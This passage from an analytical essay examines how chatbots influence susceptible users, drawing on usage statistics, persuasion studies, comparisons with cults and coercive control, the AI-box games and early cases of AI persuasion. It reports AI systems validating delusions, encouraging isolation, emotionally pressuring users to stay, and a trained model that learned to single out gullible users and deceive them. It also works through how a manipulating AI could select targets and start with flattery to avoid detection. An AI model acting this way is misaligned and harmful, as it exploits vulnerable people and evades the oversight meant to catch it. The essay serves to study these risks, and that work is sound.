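The original claim holds in a narrower form. A system deliberately pushing a susceptible person further in a direction they already lean could do at least what ChatGPT did to Brooks, because it could send the same messages. This assumes it has weeks to do so and can hide its motive and avoid safeguards. The premises about skill and intent don't undermine this narrower claim, because following the user's lead is itself a good strategy.

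This lower limit applies to what a system could do if it tried, not to how often any system will try. Ability and inclination can move in opposite directions. In *abramdemski's Shortform*, a series of brief online posts, abramdemski suggests that the newest models seem less inclined to "brainwash" people but are probably better at it when they do. Some evidence supports both claims. Several newer models endorsed fewer delusions than GPT-4o in the replayed conversations, and several were more persuasive in the conspiracy experiments. Most of the known cases involve GPT-4o, so the lower limit they set is probably below what the best models of late 2026 could do.

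The crisis cases set no useful lower limit on how much a chatbot could influence people towards whatever goal someone chooses. The evidence on that comes from the persuasion experiments, which measured changes of opinion and small actions such as signing a petition, not actions like breaking with family or writing to the security services.

Many goals lie between these two. A manipulator that needs one specific outcome from one specific person has to rely mostly on ordinary persuasion. One that would accept any of a dozen outcomes, such as distrust of an employer, a quarrel with a colleague or a leaked document, could wait to see which the person already leaned towards and encourage it. The lower limit from the crisis cases would then apply.

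## Estimating how many users are susceptible

A manipulator that can choose its targets, or doesn't mind who responds, doesn't need to be persuasive on average. Suppose chatbot A moves everyone two points towards some belief on a 100-point scale, while chatbot B moves one person in every 1,000 by 80 points and has no effect on the rest. Chatbot A's average effect is 25 times as large, so a party trying to win an election would prefer it. But someone who needed a handful of people to do something drastic would prefer chatbot B, which would strongly affect 1,000 people in every million. For that purpose, the average effect matters less than the size of the susceptible minority, the small share of users whom a given kind of influence affects strongly.

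The figures that come closest to measuring this share are from AI companies, which can search their own users' conversations for signs of trouble.

### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contained

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. A small model first discarded conversations of little relevance, such as requests for help with code, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one's potential to distort the user's beliefs, from none to severe.

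The model rated 0.076% of all the conversations as severe, or about 1 in 1,300. In these, the chatbot typically confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact. The category is broader than psychosis, though. One example in the model's instructions is a chatbot encouraging a user who wants to invest his life savings in Bitcoin according to the phases of the moon.

A conversation that could have misled a user may not have done so. In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, Opus also looked for signs that the user had adopted the false belief, such as writing "you've opened my eyes" or ending a relationship because of it. It found such signs in 0.048% of all conversations, or about 720. That is a tenth of the roughly 7,200 with moderate or severe potential.

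Sharma and colleagues think 0.048% is probably a lower bound, because people who adopt a false belief often won't tell the chatbot. The researchers also looked at each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anything the user said or did later.

The estimate could also be too high. The researchers developed the check for actual distortion by adjusting its instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of examples. If the check wrongly flagged a tenth of the 7,200 conversations, those mistakes would account for all 720. The published margin of error, 0.045% to 0.052%, covers only sampling error. The researchers tested the severity ratings more thoroughly. In 350 judgements about 50 conversations, Opus exactly matched a person's rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

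As in the crisis logs, the chatbot mostly validated what users already thought and rarely made things up, and users kept coming back. Anthropic says in its summary that these users are not "being passively manipulated" but actively seek such replies. The 0.048% is therefore mainly the share of conversations in which agreement seems to have strengthened a belief. It is little help in estimating how many people a chatbot could persuade of something they weren't already inclined to believe.

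### Vulnerable users and satisfied users

About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. That is around four times as many as had severe potential to distort beliefs. So even if every conversation with that potential involved a severely vulnerable user, about three-quarters of the conversations with such users didn't have it. People in crisis evidently aren't always easy to mislead, at least within one conversation with a chatbot that isn't set up to mislead them.

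Sharma and colleagues also looked at how much users depended on the chatbot, were emotionally attached to it or treated it as an authority. Some users called Claude "Master" or asked its permission to sleep. Potentially harmful conversations showed signs of an actual effect more often when any of these factors was more severe or the user was more vulnerable. The link was strongest for attachment and deference to the chatbot's authority. People may give more weight to advice from something they love or obey. The rating method may also contribute to the link, because the same model judged both the factors and the effects from the same transcript. A user who writes "I trust you completely, you've opened my eyes" would probably score highly on both.

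The researchers then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average. Users who had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values gave below-average ratings, often because they regretted it. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Someone who thinks the chatbot has revealed the truth has no reason to complain about it, so complaints are a poor way to find the people it has misled most. Because people choose whether to leave a rating, this sample may not represent users in general.

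### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI counts users as well as messages, and the user counts are more useful for estimating how many people are affected. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the shares below. The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, the approximate total at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
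|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. Of the two suicide figures, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. The Australian Psychological Society reported that 1.2 million users a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, but the true number is probably higher, since many people have such thoughts without making a plan.

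These numbers don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some users would have shown signs of psychosis anyway, as the number of first episodes expected by coincidence suggests, and many who mentioned suicide may have been looking for help. OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies in these three areas by 65% to 80%. Such an improvement could greatly reduce harm without changing the number of people who show signs of distress.

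Detection errors can greatly distort estimates of something this rare. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 1 healthy user in 2,000, these errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points for psychosis and mania. The announcement doesn't give the system's error rate, but it warns that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates. Applying the October rate to that total gives 630,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. This assumes the rate stayed the same, although both the users and the product changed.

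### Turning rates into people

To estimate the number of people affected from a share of conversations, we need to know how those conversations are spread among users. Suppose a million people have an average of ten conversations each, and 0.076% of those ten million conversations, or 7,600, are severely distorting. If no user had more than one of them, 7,600 people were affected, or 0.76% of users. If each affected user had 50, only 152 people were affected, or about 0.015%. Someone in a delusional spiral may well have dozens, so the lower figure could be closer to the truth. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severely distorting ones, but they don't treat that figure as a count of people.

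The estimate also depends on the period it covers. OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% is consistent with a yearly figure anywhere from 0.07% to about 3.6% of a stable group of users. The yearly figure would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and 52 times as high if different people did each week.

Rates that measure different things can also match by accident, so the similarities between these estimates aren't evidence that they are right. Bergson and colleagues say their rate at Vanderbilt, 0.013%, "converges with" OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. But theirs is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, and it includes only cases that staff wrote down. The Danish rate of 7 in 10,000 patients equals OpenAI's weekly rate for psychosis and mania, but it covers nearly three years and isn't limited to psychosis.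 Østergaard calls the Danish count "the tip of the iceberg" in a Neuroscience News article, though he thinks part of the rise in recorded cases comes from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

The number of susceptible people depends on the kind of influence and on how strong an effect has to be to count. In the conspiracy experiment, 7% of participants moved at least 40 points towards a false theory when a chatbot argued for it. That is nearly 150 times the share of Claude conversations with signs of an adopted false belief. But the participants were already unsure about the theory, the chatbot was trying to convince them, and the experiment measured a rating on a scale. The share who would do something dangerous is presumably much smaller than 7%, but we can't work out how much smaller from these figures.

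### A model that learned to single out gullible users

A manipulator with many users still has to find the susceptible ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that a chatbot can learn to do this without anyone asking it to. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe, to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users.

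In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to a drug. Only 2% of these users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, while the others came across as independent. After training, the model encouraged the 2% and gave the rest sensible advice. It could get the highest score only by treating the two groups differently, because encouragement would have lost the approval of the 98% and sensible advice would have lost the approval of the 2%.

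This model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the tests contained nothing to trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little. Filtering harmful conversations out of the data worked better. In a booking task, the filter stopped the model from telling users that failed bookings had gone through, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

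No real people took part, and the gullible users were fairly easy to recognise because another model had written their descriptions to suggest the trait. The experiment therefore shows that training can reward targeting when such cues are present, but not how well a chatbot would recognise susceptible people from their ordinary writing.

Later evidence from real users is mixed. The Claude ratings confirm one of the study's assumptions, that some people approve of replies that mislead them. But Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. This barely changed the share of harmful replies.

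That is somewhat reassuring about training on carefully collected preferences, but less so about training on raw thumbs-up ratings like those OpenAI used in its April 2025 update. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the rater. The reward model test also didn't examine whether a chatbot would treat gullible users differently.

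### Finding 1 person in 1,000

People with a rare trait are hard to identify, even with a good test. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is susceptible to some kind of influence, and a manipulator has a test that flags 90% of susceptible people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). These numbers are invented, but the accuracy figures are generous for a judgement about someone's character based on a few messages. Among a million users, the test would produce these results:

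| | Susceptible | Not susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the test | 900 | 49,950 |

The share of flagged users who are susceptible is

900 / (900 + 49,950) ≈ 1.8%

so the manipulator would approach about 55 unsuitable people for every suitable one. OpenAI describes the same problem in a footnote to its estimates, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

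If 1 in 100 of the people approached who weren't susceptible reported the attempt, and susceptible people never did, the manipulator would have a 64% chance of reaching one susceptible person before the first report, but only about a 1% chance of reaching ten. Improving the test's sensitivity would hardly help the manipulator, since the test already catches most susceptible people. Raising its specificity to 99.9% would help much more, because nearly half of the flagged users would then be susceptible.

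### Why the test may be easier than it looks

The calculation assumes that the manipulator assesses each user only once before deciding whether to approach them, but a chatbot can reassess a user with every message. If it could apply three independent tests of the same quality and approach only the people flagged by all three, about 85% of the people it approached would be susceptible, and it would still find 73% of all susceptible people. Independence is a strong assumption, however. A novelist researching a character with paranoid delusions might be wrongly flagged by all three tests for the same reason.

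Users also disclose a great deal without being asked. A man who writes that he hasn't slept for three days, that his family is against him and that only the chatbot understands him has largely identified himself as susceptible. Only a small share of conversations contain such clear disclosures, but a manipulator could wait for them. It would miss susceptible people who reveal less, which would hardly matter if it needed only a few people.

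Repeated attempts take almost no money or effort, so the main deterrent is the risk of exposure, and a manipulator can keep that low by starting with something harmless. It could praise a user's odd idea and see whether she returns to it the next day. If she ignores the praise, she has nothing to report, because chatbots routinely flatter people. Even a complaint about something more serious might look like ordinary sycophancy. I think this is the biggest weakness in the reassuring version of the calculation, which counts every approach to a user who isn't susceptible as a failed attempt that somebody might notice.

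A manipulator that starts with flattery still risks being detected. At some point it has to ask for what it wants, and a request to do something dangerous is much harder to mistake for flattery. A company that keeps the logs can also look for the same pattern across many users, even if none of them complains. How much the manipulator can learn also depends on its access. A chatbot that someone confides in every night has far more information about that person than a stranger's account has about the people it messages.

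Companies trying to protect susceptible users have the same problem. If a test of the same quality were used to find the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, only about 1 in 80 of its alerts would be correct. That's acceptable if an alert only sends the conversation to a more careful model, as OpenAI does with some sensitive conversations. A feature that alerts a friend or relative would need far fewer false alarms. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would soon offer one, letting adults name a trusted contact for it to notify when they may need support.

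The number of susceptible people also depends on which group the manipulator needs to target. If 1 in 1,000 people are susceptible, ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would include 900,000 of them. Among 200 employees with access to a particular company's files, the same rate would give an 82% chance that nobody is susceptible.

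## Comparing chatbot influence with cults and coercive control

Like a manipulator looking for 1 person in 1,000, cult recruiters approach many people to find the few who respond. But in the 1970s, many parents and some psychologists believed that cults had techniques that could convert almost anybody. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested that belief by counting how many people joined one notorious group after spending time with its recruiters.

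### Where the idea of brainwashing came from

Judge Jensen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives a short history of the idea of "brainwashing" in *United States v. Fishman* (1990). Edward Hunter, a journalist and CIA operative, wrote about it in 1951 to explain why some American prisoners in the Korean War seemed to adopt their captors' beliefs. Ten years later, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein each published a more scholarly account. Lifton's book, *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, drew on interviews with people who had undergone political re-education in Communist China. He listed eight features of the environment that had influenced them.

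| Lifton's criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members hear and whom they talk to |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events that seem spontaneous or fated |
| Demand for purity | Members must strive for a perfection nobody can reach |
| Cult of confession | Members must confess their faults, which gives the group a hold over them |
| Sacred science | Nobody may question the doctrine |
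| Loading the language | Jargon and slogans cut thinking short |
| Doctrine over person | Members must reinterpret their own experience to fit the doctrine |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides whose lives count, and outsiders' lives don't |

Schein, who had studied prisoners, called the process "coercive persuasion" and thought it could occur wherever physical, social or psychological forces kept a person from leaving. Jensen read both men as describing a continuum from extreme physical force to fully independent choice, with religious cults, college fraternities, the armed forces and Alcoholics Anonymous somewhere in between. A theory this broad is hard to apply to a particular group without a way to measure how much coercion is too much.

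### Singer's theory and what became of it

The psychologist Margaret Singer argued that cults could overcome people's free will without using force. In the mid-1980s the American Psychological Association asked her to lead a task force on the subject. In *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, Singer, Goldstein and colleagues defined a cult by its methods, which included cutting members off from family and friends, wearing them down, managing the information they received, and making them dependent on the group and afraid to leave it. The task force believed that cults had recruited many well-adjusted people from intact families, though stress, a broken romance or a very trusting nature might make someone easier to recruit. It also admitted that no reliable data existed for comparing rates of harm in religious cults and in the rest of society.

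An APA board rejected the report in its *Memorandum* (1987), saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, one of two outside reviewers, wrote that "brainwashing" was a sensational word that explained nothing. The other, Jeffrey Fisher, complained that the task force relied on press stories and anecdotes from self-selected people, which probably described unusual cases. He also pointed out that the kind of dependency it described could occur in psychotherapy and in some families. Much of the writing about "AI psychosis" is open to the same objections.

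However, the board said it had too little information to take a position, not that cults were harmless. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* criticises scholars who quote the memorandum as the profession's final judgement.

The Fishman case put Singer's theory before a court. Steven Fishman, charged with mail fraud, planned to plead insanity and blamed his state of mind partly on influence techniques that he said the Church of Scientology had used on him. Singer was ready to testify that Fishman had been eccentric and highly suggestible before he met the Church, and that its techniques had combined with his condition to leave him delusional. Fishman said he had been a member since 1979, while prosecutors said he joined in 1986, after most of the alleged fraud. People trying to work out whether a chatbot user was already ill face the same difficulties in separating a prior condition from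 outside influence and in establishing the order of events.

Jensen refused to admit the testimony about thought reform because psychologists and sociologists did not generally accept the theory. He borrowed an example to explain why the theory was hard to test. Nearly everyone hands over money to a mugger with a knife, so we can infer that the knife overcomes people's will. Only some people give to a harmless beggar, and it is much harder to say whether those who do are pressured or generous. Jensen found no agreement on whether anyone loses their free will in the second kind of situation, or on how to measure the loss. He also quoted Lifton, who thought cults were mainly a social and historical issue rather than a psychiatric one.

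### What Barker counted

The group that British and American parents feared most was the Unification Church, which the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon founded in 1954. Its young members, widely known as "Moonies", sold flowers on the street and married partners whom Moon had picked for them. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, recalls that a member asked her to study the movement. She agreed only after securing independent funding and a full list of British members, from which she could choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

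Barker also followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent of them did not join, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, Sexton's (1984) review of Barker's book, reports that about 10% of those who had agreed to attend joined for longer than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. A smaller American study of 104 potential converts produced very similar results.

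The recruiters never left guests alone, withheld important information about the Church and were intensely affectionate. In Liverpool, somebody told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. Eighteen per cent of American members said they realised only after joining that this was Moon's church. Barker still concluded that joining was much closer to a rational choice than to irresistible brainwashing, which makes the recruiters more like Jensen's beggar than the mugger.

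These figures describe people who had already volunteered for a workshop, so the success rate among everyone the recruiters stopped in the street must have been far lower. But 4% is a lot when the result is a life of full-time fundraising and an arranged marriage, which hardly any of those people would have chosen if they had never met the Church. The workshops changed a few lives completely and had little effect on most attendees. Neither an average nor interviews with converts alone would have shown this.

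Barker found little evidence that the converts were especially suggestible. When people described their ideals at the time they met the Church, the answer that best distinguished those who joined was that they had wanted "something" but did not know what. Allan Brooks might have given the same answer, as he had long felt capable of more than his life had offered.

*The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) suggests that so many people thought the Church's techniques were irresistible because they were more likely to count converts than defectors. The Church wanted to look successful and its opponents wanted it to look dangerous, so neither had much reason to correct the total. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, the chair of FAIR, an anti-cult group, protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, because so many had left. Anyone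 who collects accounts of chatbot crises has the same problem as FAIR's chair, since they hear about people who were drawn in but may miss those who pulled away.

### Coercive control

The people in Barker's study could go home when the workshop ended. *Coercive Control* (2007), by the sociologist Evan Stark, describes a form of influence that is much harder to escape. An abusive partner isolates someone from friends and family, monitors where she goes and whom she speaks to, and takes over her money and daily routine until she depends on him. He may rarely hit her. Individual acts, such as asking about a phone call or complaining about a friend, can look minor. Stark argued that police and courts missed the harm because they looked for separate assaults instead of a pattern.

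Coercive control is closer in form to a chatbot conversation than a cult is, because it needs only two people and no doctrine. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) turns the theory of coercive control into labels for testing what AI agents write, including isolation, secrecy, surveillance, restriction of autonomy and dependency. The labels identify outputs that would assist these tactics, but they don't establish that a relationship is coercive. A log could contain many such outputs even if the user was never trapped.

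The Social Media Victims Law Center, which helped bring seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, likened the effect of ChatGPT's design to emotional abuse. One plaintiff is Hannah Madden, a 32-year-old from North Carolina who had worked for a technology company. According to the summary in Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, ChatGPT convinced her that her friends were not real and that she was not human. It also allegedly pushed her to quit her job and run up debts that "divine forces" would wipe out, and advised her to turn away the police when they came to her home. Doctors later committed her to psychiatric care against her will.

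When asked about the lawsuits for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026), OpenAI said the situations were heartbreaking and that it had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. Character.AI said it had settled all the claims families had brought over alleged injuries to minors, so no court will rule on those.

### Where chatbots resemble cults and abusers

People who compare chatbots with cults and coercive control most often mention isolation. It came up in 105 of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed. That total probably includes people who just spent their evenings with a chatbot, and only advice to cut people off resembles what a cult or a controlling partner does. Chatbots have given such advice. ChatGPT told Adam Raine it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists press reports of a chatbot that encouraged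 an adult with bipolar disorder to cut off people who were helping them, and of another that described a man's parents as dangerous.

Chatbots are more available than any cult could be. The psychiatrist Tom Pollak, who has studied AI-associated delusions with Hamilton Morrin, notes in an essay (2026) that followers once waited months in an ashram to glimpse a guru. Micky Small, a writer whose story appears in OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), was soon spending more than ten hours a day with ChatGPT. A phone also removes most of the effort involved in developing a shared delusion. Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, told Nautilus in *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) that doing so with other people usually takes a lot of effort or bad luck.

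Cult recruiters and chatbots both praise people heavily, and the chatbots in the crisis logs did so in about two-thirds of their messages. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission accusing the companion app Replika of "love bombing", or overwhelming new users with declarations of love and need. *Characterizing the spiral* suggests that feeling understood can make people trust a chatbot no matter what it agrees with. But cult recruiters usually combine affection with a request, such as to stay another week or bring a friend, and ChatGPT made no comparable demand for itself when it praised Brooks.

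A sense of special mission appears in both chatbot cases and cults, but the missions differ in who shares them and who benefits. Joe Alary, a 57-year-old from Toronto, told The National in *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) that he lost tens of thousands of dollars while convinced he was helping a chatbot build an advanced "AI brain". Members of the Unification Church gave up their careers for a shared mission that brought Moon money and recruits, whereas nobody stood to gain from Alary's AI brain or from Brooks's letters to the security services.

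Users and chatbots often develop a private vocabulary. ChatGPT told Small that she was living in "spiral time" and named itself Solara. Pollak notes in *Spiralware* that personas that talk this way also seem to encourage users to spread their message. Lifton thought a cult's jargon worked by ending arguments. The chatbots' jargon may work mainly by making a vague idea sound profound, though it would also make the idea harder to explain to worried relatives.

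The comparison is weakest on control of information. Cults work to keep other sources out, but a chatbot can't stop anyone from reading a newspaper or phoning a friend, and Brooks could get a second opinion from Gemini. A chatbot can still be a bad source for someone who has stopped consulting others. Small says she repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether its claims were real, and it always said they were. She was relying on it to check its own claims.

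Several of Lifton's criteria hardly appear in the chatbot cases. Users confide a great deal, but nobody makes them confess, and the chatbots rarely demand purity. "Doctrine over person", in which a cult makes members fit its beliefs, is nearly reversed when a sycophantic chatbot changes the beliefs to fit the user. Osler similarly says that she is always at the centre of a conversation with a chatbot.

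### What the comparison lacks

Schein's account of coercive persuasion includes psychological as well as physical forces that keep a person from leaving, so it could apply to chatbot users even though they can close the app at any time. A lonely user who believes that the chatbot loves them may feel unable to leave. This constraint is much weaker than a prison camp, though, and researchers would have to demonstrate it in each case.

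A cult also has other members, who keep a newcomer company and make strange beliefs seem normal. Most users in the crisis cases were alone with the chatbot. This spares them the group's pressure, but other people may not know what is going on. Pollak worries that there is no compound for the authorities to find, only many private conversations. Groups do sometimes form later. The Reddit users in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* built a sort of religion around their chatbots' symbols, according to Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*.

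*Folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two closely connected people share, may be a better comparison because it requires no group and no plan. In the classic cases, one person had more influence than the other, and the pair were cut off from people who might have corrected them. *Speaking to no one* develops this comparison without suggesting that a chatbot literally believes anything. Osler also points out that, unlike a chatbot, a human partner has their own contact with the world and can come to doubt the story because of something they see or hear.

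Someone who leaves a cult can lose their home, their friends and, as they see it, their salvation. A person who cancels ChatGPT loses none of these, but companion apps sometimes make leaving unpleasant. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) followed 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions through diaries and interviews. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. A study of 16 people can't show how common this is, but it shows that software can put emotional pressure on someone who wants to leave.

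Perhaps the most important element missing from the chatbot cases is someone who controls the person for a purpose. Moon wanted people to accept his doctrine and work for him, and an abusive partner wants obedience. Chen and Hiniker argue that companies profit when users invest in relationships with chatbots, so the companies have a motive to keep people talking. That motive doesn't extend to what users believe; for example, OpenAI had no use for Brooks's mathematics.

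Pollak imagines people supplying the missing purpose. Gurus could release chatbot copies of themselves, and abusers could automate what he calls the labour-intensive work of coercive control, such as hours of affection followed by an attempt to break the person. He says that much of this is speculation, and complains that other psychiatrists have been surprisingly hostile to it. Barker's study gives some reason for their caution, since skilled people who used flattery and constant company in person failed with 90% of their volunteers. But the Church needed a house, a weekend and several hosts to win over a handful of people. A chatbot needs none of these, so it could be used on far more people.

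### What the comparison predicts about recovery

If the crisis cases resemble cult membership, we can expect most people to come out of them without being forced, contact with outsiders to help, and heavy-handed rescues to sometimes make matters worse. In the 1970s and 1980s, some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their beliefs. Barker found that many of those kidnapped went back to their movement more fanatical and no longer trusted their parents, although they would probably have left on their own in time.

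The chatbot survey is little help in testing the first prediction. Morrin and colleagues found a mention of recovery in only 8 of the 185 accounts, all 8 written by users, but that doesn't mean that only 4% recovered. The raters found a loss of insight in 60.0% of the accounts by relatives and others but in 22.1% of users' own, presumably because someone who still believes the chatbot has no reason to report it. Many of the 95 users who wrote in had therefore probably recovered at least partly, while many of the people whom relatives described may not have. To estimate how many people recover, researchers would have to follow everyone from the start, as Barker did.

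Individual cases fit the second prediction fairly well. Brooks gave up his theory after consulting a source outside the conversation, and now oversees the online community of a support group. Michigan Public reports that other members have also turned to one another for help. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) looked at Reddit posts by people trying to cut down on chatbots. Deleting the app worked for some but not others. In 18 of 19 posts about replacing the chatbot with a similar activity, such as writing stories or role-playing with people, users said it helped. Some users also said that spending time with friends helped. However, most of these people had a habit rather than a delusion, and those who failed to cut down may have been less likely to post.

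People can stay attached to a chatbot after they stop believing what it told them. One participant in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* accepted that the chatbot was "just an AI" and might have lied, but still told it that a true friend wouldn't walk away after one fight. The practical losses can last too. Alary became estranged from family and friends, and learning there was no AI brain would not by itself repair those relationships or return his money.

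The comparison fails for people who are psychotic. Ms. A, the patient who looked for her dead brother, relapsed after coming off her antipsychotic. Her doctors could have predicted that, but not from research on cults. Barker's advice to worried parents was in effect to stay in touch and be patient, which suits someone like Brooks. But a family that waits for a psychotic relative to lose interest in a chatbot could delay urgently needed treatment.

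## Early predictions that AI could talk people into action

After the panic over cults faded, some people still believed that the right words could overcome almost anyone's will. People who worried about advanced AI separately came to believe a version of this, long before any chatbot could hold a decent conversation. Their predictions are worth checking because they predate the crisis cases and so could not have been fitted to them.

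### The AI-box games

In the early 2000s, some people thought researchers could safely study a dangerous AI on a sealed computer connected to its makers only by text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that an AI much cleverer than people would talk its keeper into releasing it. His opponents replied that they could always say no. In 2002 he offered to play the AI against a "gatekeeper", who would get $10 if Yudkowsky failed to talk them into releasing it.

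After two games he wrote up a set of rules.

- The players type to each other in private for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can resist in any way, including by simply refusing to be convinced.
- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out.
- The AI player can lie, but can't offer or threaten anything in the real world.
- The gatekeeper can't consult friends during the game.
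- Neither player may reveal anything except the result, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. In a 2008 essay, he said he had since played three more for much higher stakes, winning one and losing two. He then stopped because he didn't like how he behaved when he was losing. Three wins out of five is impressive against gatekeepers who intended to refuse, but even if we treat the games as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for his success rate is about 15% to 95%.

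Yudkowsky insists on keeping his method secret so that sceptics can't read the winning argument and decide it would never have worked on them. People do fool themselves this way, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether a gatekeeper gave in for reasons that wouldn't apply to a real AI. For example, a player with $10 or $20 at stake might let the AI out because it makes a better story. A trusted third party could read the logs and report on this without publishing them. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

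Other people have played since, with wins on both sides. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports Tuxedage's wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's defeat. Tuxedage also changed the rules, because Yudkowsky's let the gatekeeper answer "k" to every message while browsing Facebook. Making the gatekeeper pay attention gives a better test of persuasion, but it removes a defence that real people have. The ban on consulting friends removes another, since an outside opinion freed Allan Brooks from his delusion.

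The games support the prediction only by analogy. The argument is that if a clever human can sometimes do this in two hours, a much cleverer machine could do it more reliably. This is another lower-limit argument, based on a human persuader instead of a sycophantic chatbot.

### Bostrom's superpower and Altman's forecast

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation. An AI with the last of these could recruit human supporters, persuade its gatekeepers to release it and influence what governments do. Bostrom argued that an AI good enough at improving its own intelligence could develop whatever other abilities it lacked. In his scenario, great persuasive power comes with superhuman intelligence in general, and the AI uses it as one step in a plan.

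In October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in a post that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" and warned of strange outcomes (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). The post gave no reasons, but a plausible one is that companies train chatbots on what people approve of, which gives the chatbots more practice at pleasing people than at, say, running a factory. In October 2025, he said on Conversations with Tyler that he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*).

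### Two early cases

Blake Lemoine may be the closest thing so far to a real gatekeeper. He was a Google engineer who began talking to LaMDA, an unreleased language model, in late 2021 to test it for hateful language. Over the following months he became convinced that it was sentient. He took his case to Google executives and invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA, which he said had asked for one. In June 2022 he went to the Washington Post and published an edited transcript. Google said the evidence did not support his claims and fired him that July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

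Lemoine lost his job, and LaMDA got publicity but neither legal rights nor a release. The transcript suggests that Lemoine did some of the persuading. He told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient and asked if that was true, and LaMDA agreed. Lemoine, a Christian mystic, said that his belief in LaMDA's sentience rested on his religion. Google said that hundreds of its staff had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims.

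The second case comes from LessWrong, an online forum where many people had been discussing AI boxes for years. In January 2023, a user called blaked posted *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, about several days with a character on Character.AI. He was condescending about language models at first, but he fell in love with the character, debated with it whether containing it was ethical, and fantasised about improving its abilities. He wrote that if it had been a real general AI, he might have been helpless to resist letting it out.

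The episode seems to have caused him only some distress, and the character gained nothing. His account is better evidence about feelings than about actions, since he was in no position to release an AI. But he became attached even though he knew the box argument and had been dismissive of the technology.

### Thongbue Wongbandue

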